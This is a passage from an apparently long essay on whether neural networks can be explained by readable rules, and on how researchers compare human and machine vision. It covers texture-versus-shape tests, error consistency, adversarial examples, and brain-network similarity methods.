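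Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn objected the same year that thought is too orderly for this account. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". They explained this by supposing that thoughts are built from parts, and that the part for Mary stays the same wherever it appears. They argued that a network with such parts is just one way of building a machine that follows rules about symbols, so the exact rules are at the level of concepts after all. If a network has no such parts, they said, there is no explanation for why its abilities come in matching sets like this.

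Their argument matters here because orderly behaviour can probably be described briefly. With a hundred names and fifty verbs, there are 100 × 50 × 100 = 500,000 sentences of the form "John loves Mary". A system that handles them all consistently could work from 150 word meanings and one rule about word order, while a system whose behaviour has no order might need an entry for every sentence.

The evidence on networks was mixed for a long time. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers built several tests that train a network on some combinations of words and then test it on new ones. Barman and colleagues note that performance dropped substantially on the new combinations. Today's chatbots have no trouble telling who loves whom. Their success makes the need to explain it more pressing, but it doesn't prove that they contain fixed parts of the kind Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. Smolensky could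 reply that patterns which vary only slightly between contexts would produce nearly the same behaviour. Following Davies's idea, researchers could alter whatever represents Mary in one sentence and check whether the effect carries over to other sentences about her. If it does, the sentences share a part.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised artificial intelligence for decades, argued that skill lies in a continuous loop between body and world, in which each movement changes what a person perceives and each perception changes the next movement. A learner driver changes gear at the speed the instructor has named, but Dreyfus held that an experienced driver has stopped applying such rules rather than learned to apply them faster. He thought no fixed list of rules could capture this kind of skill. His account of what experts consult is persuasive, but engineers routinely describe feedback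 loops with equations, and, as Polanyi accepted, an observer can work out how a cyclist balances.

### An argument from expert systems

The strongest recent claim goes beyond saying that large networks are hard to explain. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that the abilities that make language models worth having are exactly those that no readable set of rules can capture. The argument is a proof by contradiction:

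1. Suppose that someone could fully explain a language model.
2. A full explanation would be a set of human-readable rules that describes the model's behaviour on every input.
3. Such a set of rules would be equivalent to an expert system.
4. History shows that expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. The rules therefore cannot cover everything the model can do.
6. This contradicts the supposition.

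In the 1980s, engineers interviewed experts and turned their answers into if-then rules. The resulting programs worked in some narrow fields but failed as a general method. Cheng concludes that the rules captured only the shallowest part of what the experts knew.

The argument changes the meaning of "expert system" between steps 3 and 4. In step 3 the term covers every possible set of readable rules, including those nobody has thought of, but in step 4 it covers only the systems people built, which were limited to what specialists could put into words and engineers had time to type in. We can infer little from the weakness of those systems about rules found in other ways, such as by studying a trained network.

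Towell and Shavlik gave an early example of rules found that way in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* (1991). They combined existing rules about molecular biology with neural networks, trained the networks, and extracted new rules that experts could read. The extracted rules were almost as accurate as the networks and did better than rules from a program that revised the original rules directly. Problems in molecular biology are much narrower than conversation, so this does not show that readable rules exist for a chatbot, only that we cannot judge every rule set by the ones people wrote first. To repair step 4, Cheng would have to show that no readable rules, however obtained, could match a language model, which is what the argument was meant to prove.

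A printout of a model's program and all its weights is a finite set of rules with exactly the model's abilities. The claim that rules are too weak to match a learned model can therefore be true, at most, of rules that a person can read.

Even if the proof worked, it would show only that the rules don't capture something about the model, which need not be the part that makes the model valuable. For example, a network might add numbers correctly except for a few hundred scattered errors with no pattern. A full explanation would need a long list of errors, but the valuable part, addition, could be explained in a paragraph.

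Cheng also rejects the idea that machines could do the explaining for us, arguing that Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a model from fully describing itself and that a larger model would need an explanation of its own. But Gödel's theorem is about which truths a consistent formal system can prove. It does not stop a system from containing its own description, and programmers have long written programs that print their own complete code. We can also use a larger model's explanation of a smaller one without understanding the larger model, because we can check the explanation against what the smaller model does.

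In the same paper, Cheng makes a separate argument that does not depend on expert systems. It uses an old Chinese story from the *Zhuangzi*, in which Cook Ding carves an ox with perfect skill. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he has just used. Cheng argues that when every quantity depends continuously on all the others, the skill is impossible to write down, however many rules we allow. This is probably true of simple if-then rules, but not of descriptions in general. In the solar system, every planet's path depends on the changing positions of all the others, yet Newton's law of gravitation fits on one line. Cheng counts formulas among our "discrete" tools, but a formula made of separate symbols can describe a continuous relationship exactly.

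### How short a description can be

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that computes it, so it measures how short a full description of the function can be. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses this measure to state what he calls the Complexity Gap Theorem. If an explanation is shorter than the shortest program for a model by more than a fixed allowance that depends on the programming language, its output differs from the model's on at least one input.

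Any program shorter than the shortest one that computes a model's function must disagree with the model on at least one input. If it agreed on every input, it would compute the same function, and the model's shortest program would not be the shortest.

The result is correct but weaker than it sounds, because it guarantees only one disagreement. The three-by-three grid of dark and light squares has 2⁹ = 512 possible pictures, so a table that labels each one T or L takes 512 bits. A much shorter rule could label 511 of them correctly, and for most purposes it would be an excellent explanation. Adding the one exception would take only nine more bits, enough to identify any of the 512 pictures.

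The theorem also compares the explanation with the shortest possible program, not with the network's list of weights. A network might use a million weights to add two numbers, but the shortest program that does the same thing would be tiny. No general method can find the shortest program for a given function, so nobody can simply measure how much a particular network's description could shrink.

There are 2⁵¹² ways to label the 512 pictures, but far fewer short descriptions, because each extra bit only doubles the number available. Fewer than one labelling in 500 has a description even ten bits shorter than its table, so almost every possible labelling is as good as random. Training does not pick a labelling at random, though. A network that does well on new photographs has found a real pattern in Dennett's sense, so some shortening should be possible. But even reducing billions of numbers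 to a few million would leave far too much to read.

The same paper also covers smooth functions, whose output cannot change suddenly. Rao describes them by dividing the range of each input into parts and listing one value for every combination. With ten parts per input, two inputs need a hundred values and nine need a billion, so he concludes that explanations grow exponentially with the number of inputs. The list does grow this way, but some smooth functions have much shorter descriptions. The sum of nine inputs, for example, can be described in one line. Rao argues more convincingly that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to be accurate for some combinations of input values.

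A short program can also be useless to a reader. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe, compressing a file makes it shorter but no easier to understand.

### Short rules that do not help

Stephen Wolfram, the physicist who created the software Mathematica, has a different reason for doubting that we can explain machine learning. He calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no quicker way to find out what it will do than to run it. His best-known example, Rule 30, starts with one dark cell in a row of light ones. In each new row, a cell is dark if exactly one of these conditions is true: the cell to its upper left is dark, or at least one of the cells directly above and to its upper right is dark.

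```
.....#.....
....###....
...##..#...
..##.####..
.##..#...#.
##.####.###
```

The rule can be stated in one sentence, but the pattern it produces soon looks disorderly, and Wolfram considers it irreducible. In Cheng's account of the argument, requiring machine learning to be understandable would prevent it from using the power of such processes.

This is almost the opposite of the difficulty that Rao describes. A random table has no short description, but anyone who has the table can look up an answer immediately. Rule 30 has a very short description, but a person who has memorised it still has to work through the rows to find out what row 10,000 looks like. We could state such an algorithm and still be unable to predict its output in our heads. It is an open question whether trained networks depend on processes like this. A network that labels a photograph passes it through a fixed number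 of layers, so the computation has a definite end, but parts of it might still have no shortcut.

### Four different claims

The claim that a learned system follows no algorithm anyone can state can mean at least four things, and people often defend one meaning with evidence for another.

The claim that a learned system follows no statable algorithm can mean that no algorithm exists. This is false for a network running on a digital computer, because the program and its weights are an algorithm. Smolensky did not dispute that, since he located the exact description at the level of the neurons. Dreyfus came closer to denying that an algorithm exists for human skill, for which nobody has a written program.

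Saying that a learned system follows no statable algorithm can mean that no short algorithm exists for what it does. This is certainly true of most possible functions, and it may be true of what large language models do as a whole, though it could be false of particular things they do, such as adding numbers or completing a sentence about the Eiffel Tower. Finding a short description that works would refute the claim for the task it covers. Proving the claim is much harder because, as Marr warned, failing to find a short description does not show that none exists.

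Saying that a learned system follows no statable algorithm can mean that nobody has found one. This is currently true of large language models as a whole, but it reflects the limits of what researchers have worked out as much as the nature of the networks. The failure of expert systems supports this kind of claim, because experts and engineers tried to write down the rules for many tasks and did not manage to.

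Finally, it can mean that the algorithm does not use human concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi divide a network's concepts into those people already have, those people could learn with a good explanation, and alien concepts, which no explanation could convey. They argue that interpretability research can succeed only if alien concepts play little part in what networks do, and they call the hope that this is true the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form of the principle holds that people could understand everything important to a network's behaviour, and the weak form that they could understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer the principle as a conjecture and give no argument that it is true.

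People can understand a concept even if they would not have thought of it themselves. The trained letter neuron compared the number of dark squares among 2, 3 and 5 with the number among 4, 7 and 9. We have no words for these groups and wouldn't normally use them to describe a T, but a child could quickly learn to apply the rule.

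## Tests in which people and networks judge the same images

An ordinary picture of a cat contains a cat's outline, fur, whiskers and quite often a sofa. These cues nearly always appear together, so, as with the ears and pupils of cats and dogs, correct labels don't show which of them a network uses. Experimenters have to pull the cues apart. Letters can illustrate how:

```
L L L L L
    L
    L
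    L
    L
```

It is correct to call this either a T, based on how the pieces are arranged, or an L, based on the pieces themselves.

### A cat in elephant skin

In the best-known experiment of this kind, described in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) repainted photographs of one object with the surface pattern of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 of these cue-conflict images from 16 everyday categories. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. The noise was meant to cut short the brain's later processing, because the networks pass an image through their layers only once. The researchers told people that there was no right or wrong answer.

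The researchers showed the same images to four convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small detectors across the whole picture. All four had learned from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Many of the repainted images were hard for both people and networks, so the researchers compared only answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

| Observer | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
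|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The networks had classified all the original pictures correctly, both the whole objects and the patches of skin or fur. Their scores on ordinary photographs would not have suggested this difference.

Training on ImageNet probably led the networks to rely on texture. A network that used only patches nine pixels wide, far too small to contain the outline of a cat, had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues then gave every photograph in ImageNet the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped identify the object. The patch network's top-five accuracy on these images was only 10%. A new ResNet-50 trained on them chose the shape 81% of the time, compared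 with 22% for the same architecture trained on the ordinary photographs.

Some newer networks mostly choose the shape. In 2023 Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues at Google reported that a much larger network, ViT-22B, did so 87% of the time, and Priyank Jaini and colleagues reported 99% for a classifier built from an image generator, which is more than people score. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) also finds that generative models lean much more towards shape than traditional CNNs do. Language seems to matter too. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), small networks trained with guidance from text relied less on texture. In 2024 Paul Gavrikov and colleagues tested chatbots that accept images and moved shape choices between 49% and 72% by rewording the prompt.

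*Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) cites work on ambiguous pictures in which most vision-language models (networks that take in both images and text) settled on one reading, and rewording the prompt changed that reading more than altering the picture did. This makes it hard to say what such a model's default reading is when nobody has told it what to look for. Responding to instruction doesn't in itself distinguish these models from people, since a person who sees the duck-rabbit as a duck can also be told to look for the rabbit.

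Two papers also criticise the test. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that some of the images barely contain one of their two cues. In one, elephant-skin texture hides the keyboard. They also object that the shape-preference score depends only on the ratio of shapes to textures recognised, so a network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures scores the same as one that recognises 80% and 20%. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) adds that the borrowed textures kept some colour and local shape, and that clicking on icons may have encouraged people to match outlines.

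Kim and colleagues made cleaner pictures of shapes and textures and checked them with 88 people, who agreed with each other much more than they did about the old ones. ResNet-50's preference for texture fell from 0.77 on the old images to 0.49 on the new ones, on a scale where 0.5 means no preference. But the new test measures how well a network recognises each cue in a pure form, whereas the original experiment measured which cue it follows when a single picture contains both. A network that does equally well with pure shapes and pure textures might still follow the texture when the two are combined.

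My reading of the evidence would be too strong if it made texture a permanent mark of machine vision.

ResNet-50 switched to shape when its training pictures changed, and later networks have done so without any special pictures.

### Counting shared mistakes

Cue conflicts test one pair of cues that somebody thought of in advance. A more general approach is to look at which images each observer gets wrong. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured this with error consistency, which is how far two observers err on the same items beyond what their accuracies alone predict. The formula, known as Cohen's kappa, comes from the social sciences:

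kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two observers agree on an image if both get it right or both get it wrong. Suppose each of them is right about 80 images out of 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, both should be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the images and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they should agree on 68% by chance. If they actually agree on 76 images, kappa is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.08 / 0.32 = 0.25.

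| Images both get wrong | Images they agree on | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 68 | 0 |
| 8 | 76 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 100 | 1 |

Accuracy is 80% in every row.

On the cue-conflict images, the networks made the same mistakes as each other, but not the same ones as people. The average kappa between two people was 0.331, while between a person and ResNet-50 it was 0.068, barely above chance. AlexNet, from 2012, scored 0.080 with people. CORnet-S, a network built to imitate the primate visual system and at the time one of the best at predicting brain activity, scored 0.066 with people but 0.711 with ResNet-50.

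A high kappa doesn't prove that two observers work alike. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of quicksort and mergesort, two methods for sorting a list that take different steps but always produce the same output. They treat shared errors as necessary for a shared strategy. That is a little too strict, because Marr's child who misreads a 7 follows the same steps as the cash register and still makes errors of her own. Since people have such lapses, it is fairer to compare a network's kappa with the kappa between two people than with a perfect 1.

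A year later Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 90 people and 52 networks on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes, rotated pictures and pictures covered in noise. The best networks now matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the sets. On 12 sets, though, the errors of the more accurate networks were no more human-like than those of the others. On the other five (sketches, silhouettes, edges, cue conflicts and blurred images), errors became more human-like as accuracy rose, and the errors of networks trained on very large collections were closest to people's.

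CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images, had the most human-like errors overall. The number of images can't fully explain this, because another network trained on 300 million was very accurate but made different errors from people. Geirhos (2022), in *Do machines see like humans?*, says that none of the networks with more human-like errors was particularly faithful to biology, and compares the hope of copying the brain to building aeroplanes with feathers.

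Rankings of individual networks on these data are not very reliable. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) calculated the margins of error and found that they overlap too much to resolve the differences between models, although the gap between people and networks remained. *LAION-C* (2025) reports kappas between 0.15 and 0.45 on a newer set of distorted images.

Averaging over easy and impossible images can also mislead, since an image that nobody recognises gives no evidence about how people recognise things. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do machines fail like humans?*, went back to the 2021 data and graded each distortion by how much it reduced human accuracy. With mild distortions, CNNs' errors were more like people's than were those of vision transformers, which are networks that compare patches from all over the image with each other. With severe distortions,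 the vision transformers' errors were more like people's. Vision-language models were the most consistently close to people, but none agreed with people as much as people agree with each other.

Xu and colleagues also checked whether two observers who were both wrong gave the same wrong answer, which kappa does not measure. For mild distortions, several networks came near the human level on this measure, so people and networks apparently make the same mistake on some pictures.

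*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 networks, including recent versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, on 80 black silhouettes that ten people had already labelled. People were right 71.9% of the time, and the average kappa between two people, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.489. Thirty-four networks were more accurate than people, but thirty of those had a lower kappa with people than people had with each other.

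| Observer | Accuracy | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.489 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85.1% | 0.493 |
| SigLIP | 83.8% | 0.365 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 0.329 |

Four models misjudged the same silhouettes as people about as consistently as two people do. No network did so in the earlier studies' overall results. The trend is not steady, because Claude Opus 4.7 scored much lower than the older 4.6. The margins of error are also wide because the test used eighty images, and scores for individual pairs of people ranged from 0.150 to 0.812.

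Kappa is also less useful for judging very accurate models. A network's kappa with people must approach 0 as its accuracy approaches 100%, as *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) explains. A network that is never wrong agrees with an 80% accurate person on 80% of the images, which is also the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is 0 however the network works. At 95% accuracy, the highest possible kappa with that person is about 0.35. This limit doesn't explain SigLIP's low kappa on the silhouettes, because GPT-5.4 Pro was slightly more accurate and scored higher. But kappa will become less informative as models make fewer mistakes, unless experimenters keep finding harder images.

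### Broken outlines and clouds of points

People recognise objects in cave paintings and cartoons, which contain little except outlines. Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, tested how much of an outline is needed to recognise an object. They showed 50 people and 1,038 networks objects from 12 categories, such as bananas and shovels, with the outlines broken into fragments. People began with the most broken version and saw progressively fuller ones until they could pick the object from the 12 choices. Their accuracy ranged from about 20% to 80%, depending on how much of the outline was left. Most networks stayed only slightly above chance (about 8%) at every level of fragmentation. All the people and networks identified the original colour photographs perfectly.

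Some fragments were short lines that pointed along the outline, and others were dots with no direction. People did better with the lines, which suggests that they used each line's direction to find the next. Some networks also did better with the lines.

*Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Herzog and Schrimpf, 2025), an earlier paper from the same laboratory, reports that networks trained on about five billion images begin to approach human performance, but the 2026 abstract places every network far below people on the fragmented images. Both can be true only if "begin to approach" still leaves a wide gap. The 2025 paper also reports that training networks to join up contours gave them a strong preference for shape.

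Networks of this general type can join fragments. John (2025), in *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step*, describes experiments by Fenil Doshi, Talia Konkle and George Alvarez with AlexNet, which lacks the feedback connections that many neuroscientists had assumed were necessary for this. AlexNet failed at first, but learned to do it when each layer took in a somewhat wider area than the last and the training contours curved gently, by about 20 degrees. People are also best at detecting contours with that curvature. Versions did much worse when their early layers took in only a tiny area at a time and the whole image was available only at the top.

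Work on three-dimensional shape has gone further in finding out what makes a network behave like a person. Santa Fe Institute's *Do deep learning models recognize 3D shapes in the same way* (2026) describes a study, published in March 2026, in which Shuhao Fu and colleagues showed people and two networks objects made only of points in space, like a chair reduced to a cloud of dots. In three experiments, they thinned out the points, distorted the local geometry, or scrambled the object's parts. People coped well with the first two changes but did much worse with scrambled parts, so they were probably relying on the overall arrangement.

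One of the networks, the Point Transformer, behaved more like people than the other, a convolutional network called DGCNN. Fu and colleagues removed components one at a time and found that the important one was hierarchical downsampling, rather than the transformer design. Hierarchical downsampling replaces the points, stage by stage, with fewer points that summarise larger regions. The Point Transformer became less human-like when this component was removed, and DGCNN became more human-like when it was added. Because the resemblance depended on one component, this is better evidence about the process the networks use than a high score would be. The result also fits Buckner's account of abstraction, in which each layer discards some detail and keeps what the details have in common.

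### Patterns that people do not see

An adversarial example is an input with small, computed changes designed to make a network misclassify it. An altered photograph of a dog may look unchanged to a person while a network confidently labels it a cat. For several years, many researchers took this as proof that networks had learned to recognise very little and that their success came from a trick that failed easily.

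Andrew Ilyas and colleagues gave a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They altered pictures so that a network misclassified them, then labelled each picture with the network's wrong answer. To a person, the labels make no sense, with dogs labelled as cats and ships as frogs. They trained a new network only on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs of ten kinds of thing. It classified about 63% correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

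The new network could only have learned this from the alterations, since the visible objects had the wrong labels. So the alterations must contain patterns that go with cats and frogs in ordinary photographs, although people don't notice them. By Dennett's standard these patterns are real, because they carry over to new cases. The network resembles Brown, who bets on an order that Jones treats as noise. On this explanation, a network fooled by an adversarial example has found a pattern that people don't use and that somebody has tampered with.

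Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone doubted that people are unable to see what a network responds to. In *Humans Can Decipher Adversarial Images* (2019), they showed people images that had fooled networks and asked them to guess the network's label. People chose that label over an alternative more often than chance. But many of the images were visibly odd patterns rather than photographs with invisible changes, and people can guess a network's label without seeing that object in the image themselves. When Marin Dujmović and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2020, they found weaker agreement that depended heavily on the choice of images and alternative labels.

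Experiments have found that subtle changes designed to mislead networks also have small effects on people. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues showed in 2018 that some altered images could sway people who saw them for less than a tenth of a second. In 2023 Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit, showed people two altered copies of one photograph, and asked a question such as which looked more like a cat. People picked the copy altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than two steps on a scale of 256. Human vision is apparently somewhat sensitive to the patterns that mislead networks, but far too little for anyone to mistake a dog for a cat.

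Buckner argued in 2020 that such patterns may be artefacts, rather than features or bugs. Artefacts arise from the interaction between the world and the instrument used to observe it, as lens flare does in a photograph. They can be reliable guides once people understand where they come from. The Doppler effect, for example, shifts the light of a moving star, which can obscure the star's true colour, but astronomers use the shift to measure how fast the star is moving. Buckner argues that we can't tell whether a network ought to ignore these patterns until we understand their origin in the same way. This seems right. The 63% result shows that the patterns predict labels in photographs of a certain kind, but it doesn't show whether they come from cats themselves or from the way people photograph and store pictures of cats.

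Networks trained to resist alterations that people cannot see resemble people in some ways but not others, which suggests that invisible patterns may not be the main difference between human and machine vision. In the 2021 experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, the more strongly a network had been trained this way, the more it relied on shape, as people do. But turning the pictures by 90 degrees halved these networks' accuracy, and they did worse with random noise.

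Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether networks that resist adversarial changes to images categorise pictures as people do. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each designed so that two such networks would give conflicting labels, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of four networks matched an individual person's choice between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, whereas the majority choice among other people matched it at least 85% of the time.

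The 50% average is weaker evidence against the networks than it seems, because the test's design guaranteed it. The two networks disagreed on every image, so exactly one of them matched the person. The more informative result is that none of the four matched people's choices more often than the others. A fairer comparison comes from 17 other resistant networks that played no part in making or choosing the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Resisting alterations brings a network somewhat closer to human categories but leaves a clear gap.

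### Are networks models of human vision?

Some neuroscientists think image networks are the best available models of human vision, largely because the networks predict people's judgements and brain activity better than older models. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues attacked this view in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023), published in a journal that prints replies alongside the article.

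Bowers and colleagues objected mainly that cues such as shape and texture are correlated in ordinary photographs, so a network that relies entirely on texture can predict the responses of a person who relies entirely on shape. A high prediction score therefore doesn't show that the two work alike. Bowers and colleagues wanted researchers to vary one factor at a time, as psychologists have long done, and see whether people and networks respond in the same way. They argued that when researchers had done this, the networks had explained almost none of the findings. As examples, they cited evidence that networks prefer texture and are poor at representing how the parts of an object relate.

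Tal Golan and colleagues replied that neural networks are a language for stating hypotheses rather than a single hypothesis, so the failure of a network trained on ImageNet counts against that network, and researchers can build another with a different design or training. Katherine Hermann and colleagues recommended training networks on tasks more like those people face. James DiCarlo and colleagues defended common tests on which all models compete, and asked for rival models that can take an actual image and produce an answer, which verbal theories of vision can't do.

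Another reply, *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023), conceded much of the criticism. It argued that networks were matching people less well as they became more accurate, but that better data and learning methods could correct this. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) takes a similar approach by training networks on images that change as a child's eyesight does.

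Golan and colleagues have good evidence for their defence of neural networks. Training on painted photographs made ResNet-50 rely on shape instead of texture, and one added component made DGCNN respond more like people to scrambled objects. Neither result makes sense if the whole family of networks is wrong about vision. But if researchers can always answer a failure with a new network, a network's success is little evidence about people until someone identifies which of its properties matter, as Fu and colleagues did.

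The objection about correlated cues is still valid, and it also applies to error consistency. Two observers may fail on the same silhouette simply because the silhouette is bad. The four models that matched people on Athreya and Malladi's images passed a test that most networks fail, but nobody has varied the silhouettes one feature at a time to find out why they passed.

### Performance and competence

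*Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that a failure on a test can mislead, just as a success can. It borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does in particular circumstances. A fluent speaker who stumbles over a sentence while out of breath still knows the grammar. Similarly, people see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze. If a person misses a change of a few pixels that alters a network's answer, this limit of the eye may be the reason, and the person and the network might otherwise interpret the picture alike. Firestone recommended putting similar limits on people and networks before drawing conclusions.

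*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* found that networks behave more like people when a filter removes fine detail from their images. At least part of the difference in behaviour therefore came from a difference in how much visual detail people and networks take in.

Restricting how people view images can change whether they outperform models. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the same questions about images to 153 people and 20 vision-language models. When people saw an image for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question, they were right 66.9% of the time, and 13 models did better. When people read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they were right 81.0% of the time, and only 6 models did better. Of the 101 benchmark reports they examined, half gave no human score and only one stated a time limit for its human participants.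 A claim that a model is "superhuman" at answering questions about pictures may therefore depend on testing conditions that were not reported.

People also failed for reasons that had little to do with recognition. Thirteen of 14 chatbot-type models correctly answered a question about a tiny detail in a large picture, but no more than two in five people did under any condition, quite possibly because the detail was too small to see on the screen.

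The choice of task can also favour the machine. *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (2026) followed Firestone's advice, using photographs of household objects in unusual positions. Choosing among ten labels, people were right 86% of the time after 50 milliseconds and 92% after 200. Three networks scored slightly higher than people did at 50 milliseconds, but the difference was too small to be conclusive. A fixed list of labels suits networks because designers can train them on exactly those labels. When they had to name the objects without a list, people did about as well as before, but the networks did worse unless they had further training.

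The way researchers select images can create a difference between people and machines. In 2016, Shimon Ullman and colleagues cropped photographs until people could only just recognise them, then cropped them slightly more. Human accuracy fell by 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, while machine accuracy fell by only 0.14. They concluded that people use features that the machines lacked. But they had chosen the crops at the point where people fail. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) reports that when other researchers chose crops at the point where a network fails, the network had the larger drop in accuracy and people had a small one.

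The same doubt applies to a recent study of video. Rahmaniboldaji, Rybansky and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Divergence in Ego-Centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations*, showed more than 3,000 people clips of kitchen tasks filmed from the cook's point of view. They cropped each clip to the smallest region in which people could still tell what was happening, and then cropped it further. People's accuracy dropped sharply, while that of the one model tested declined gradually. But a sharp drop for people was likely because the starting crops were already at the limit of what people could recognise. The analysis of what was in the crops is more persuasive. People failed when the crop removed the hands and the object they were handling. The model often relied on the surrounding kitchen instead, and in some cases its confidence rose as the picture shrank.

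## Comparisons of internal representations in brains and networks

Many researchers compare what happens inside brains and networks, as well as the answers they give. Electrodes can record individual neurons in a monkey's brain, while scanners and electrodes on the scalp give a less detailed picture of activity in a person's brain. A program can read the exact output of every neuron in a network. Researchers usually call a network's neurons "units", which distinguishes them from neurons in a brain.

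Most of this work concerns the ventral stream, a chain of brain areas involved in recognising objects. It runs from V1, at the back of the brain, to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). In this field, a representation is the pattern of activity that an image produces across many neurons or network units. Researchers cannot compare these patterns neuron by neuron, because no unit in a network is known to correspond to a particular neuron in a brain.

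### Predicting neurons from units

One way round this is to look for a weighted mixture of units that behaves like a given neuron. Here is an invented example with two units:

| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Brain neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Apple | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Car | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Dog | 4 | 1 | 8 |

For the first three pictures, the neuron's response is exactly twice unit 1 plus unit 2. For the dog, the same formula predicts 9, and the actual response was 8. The weights were chosen without the dog picture, so the close prediction is some evidence that the mixture has captured what the neuron responds to.

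Brain-Score, a public ranking of vision models, does this with real recordings and far more units. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) describes the procedure. Researchers average each neuron's activity between 70 and 170 milliseconds after a picture appears, choose the weights using 90% of the pictures, and test them on the other 10%. They repeat this ten times with different test pictures, and normally report the layer that predicts best. A common score is the share of variance explained, which is the square of the correlation between predicted and actual responses, so a score of 50% means a correlation of about 0.71.

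The fitting in this method makes it easy for a network to score well. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022) points out that, in principle, one unit with roughly the right preferences could account for thousands of brain cells, and an early layer of a network could account for a late area of the brain. Matching each neuron to a single unit would be much stricter, perhaps too strict, since even two monkeys' neurons don't match exactly one to one. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) finds little consensus on the right method and proposes a compromise that allows only the kind of fitting needed to predict one animal's neurons from another's.

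### Comparing similarity tables

The other main method, representational similarity analysis, needs no fitting, because it compares relations between pictures. Suppose that we have recorded three brain neurons and two units:

| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 8 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Dog | 7 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Car | 1 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 6 |

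A simple way to measure the distance between two pictures is to add up the differences in the activity they produce. In the brain, the cat and the dog are 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 apart. Doing the same for every pair gives one table of distances for the brain and another for the network.

```
   Brain                     Network
       cat  dog  car             cat  dog  car
  cat    0    2   19        cat    0    3    8
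  dog    2    0   17        dog    3    0    9
  car   19   17    0        car    8    9    0
```

Each table contains three distances, since every pair appears twice. From smallest to largest, the brain's order is cat–dog, dog–car, cat–car, and the network's is cat–dog, cat–car, dog–car. The rank correlation between them is

1 − 6*S* / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of pairs and *S* is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Two pairs are one rank out, so *S* = 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. Identical orders would give 1, and opposite orders −1. Brain and network agree here that the car is the odd one out, but disagree about which animal is less like it.

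Real studies use hundreds or thousands of pictures, and usually measure the distance between two patterns as one minus their correlation. The number of neurons doesn't have to match the number of units, and researchers don't adjust weights to improve the score.

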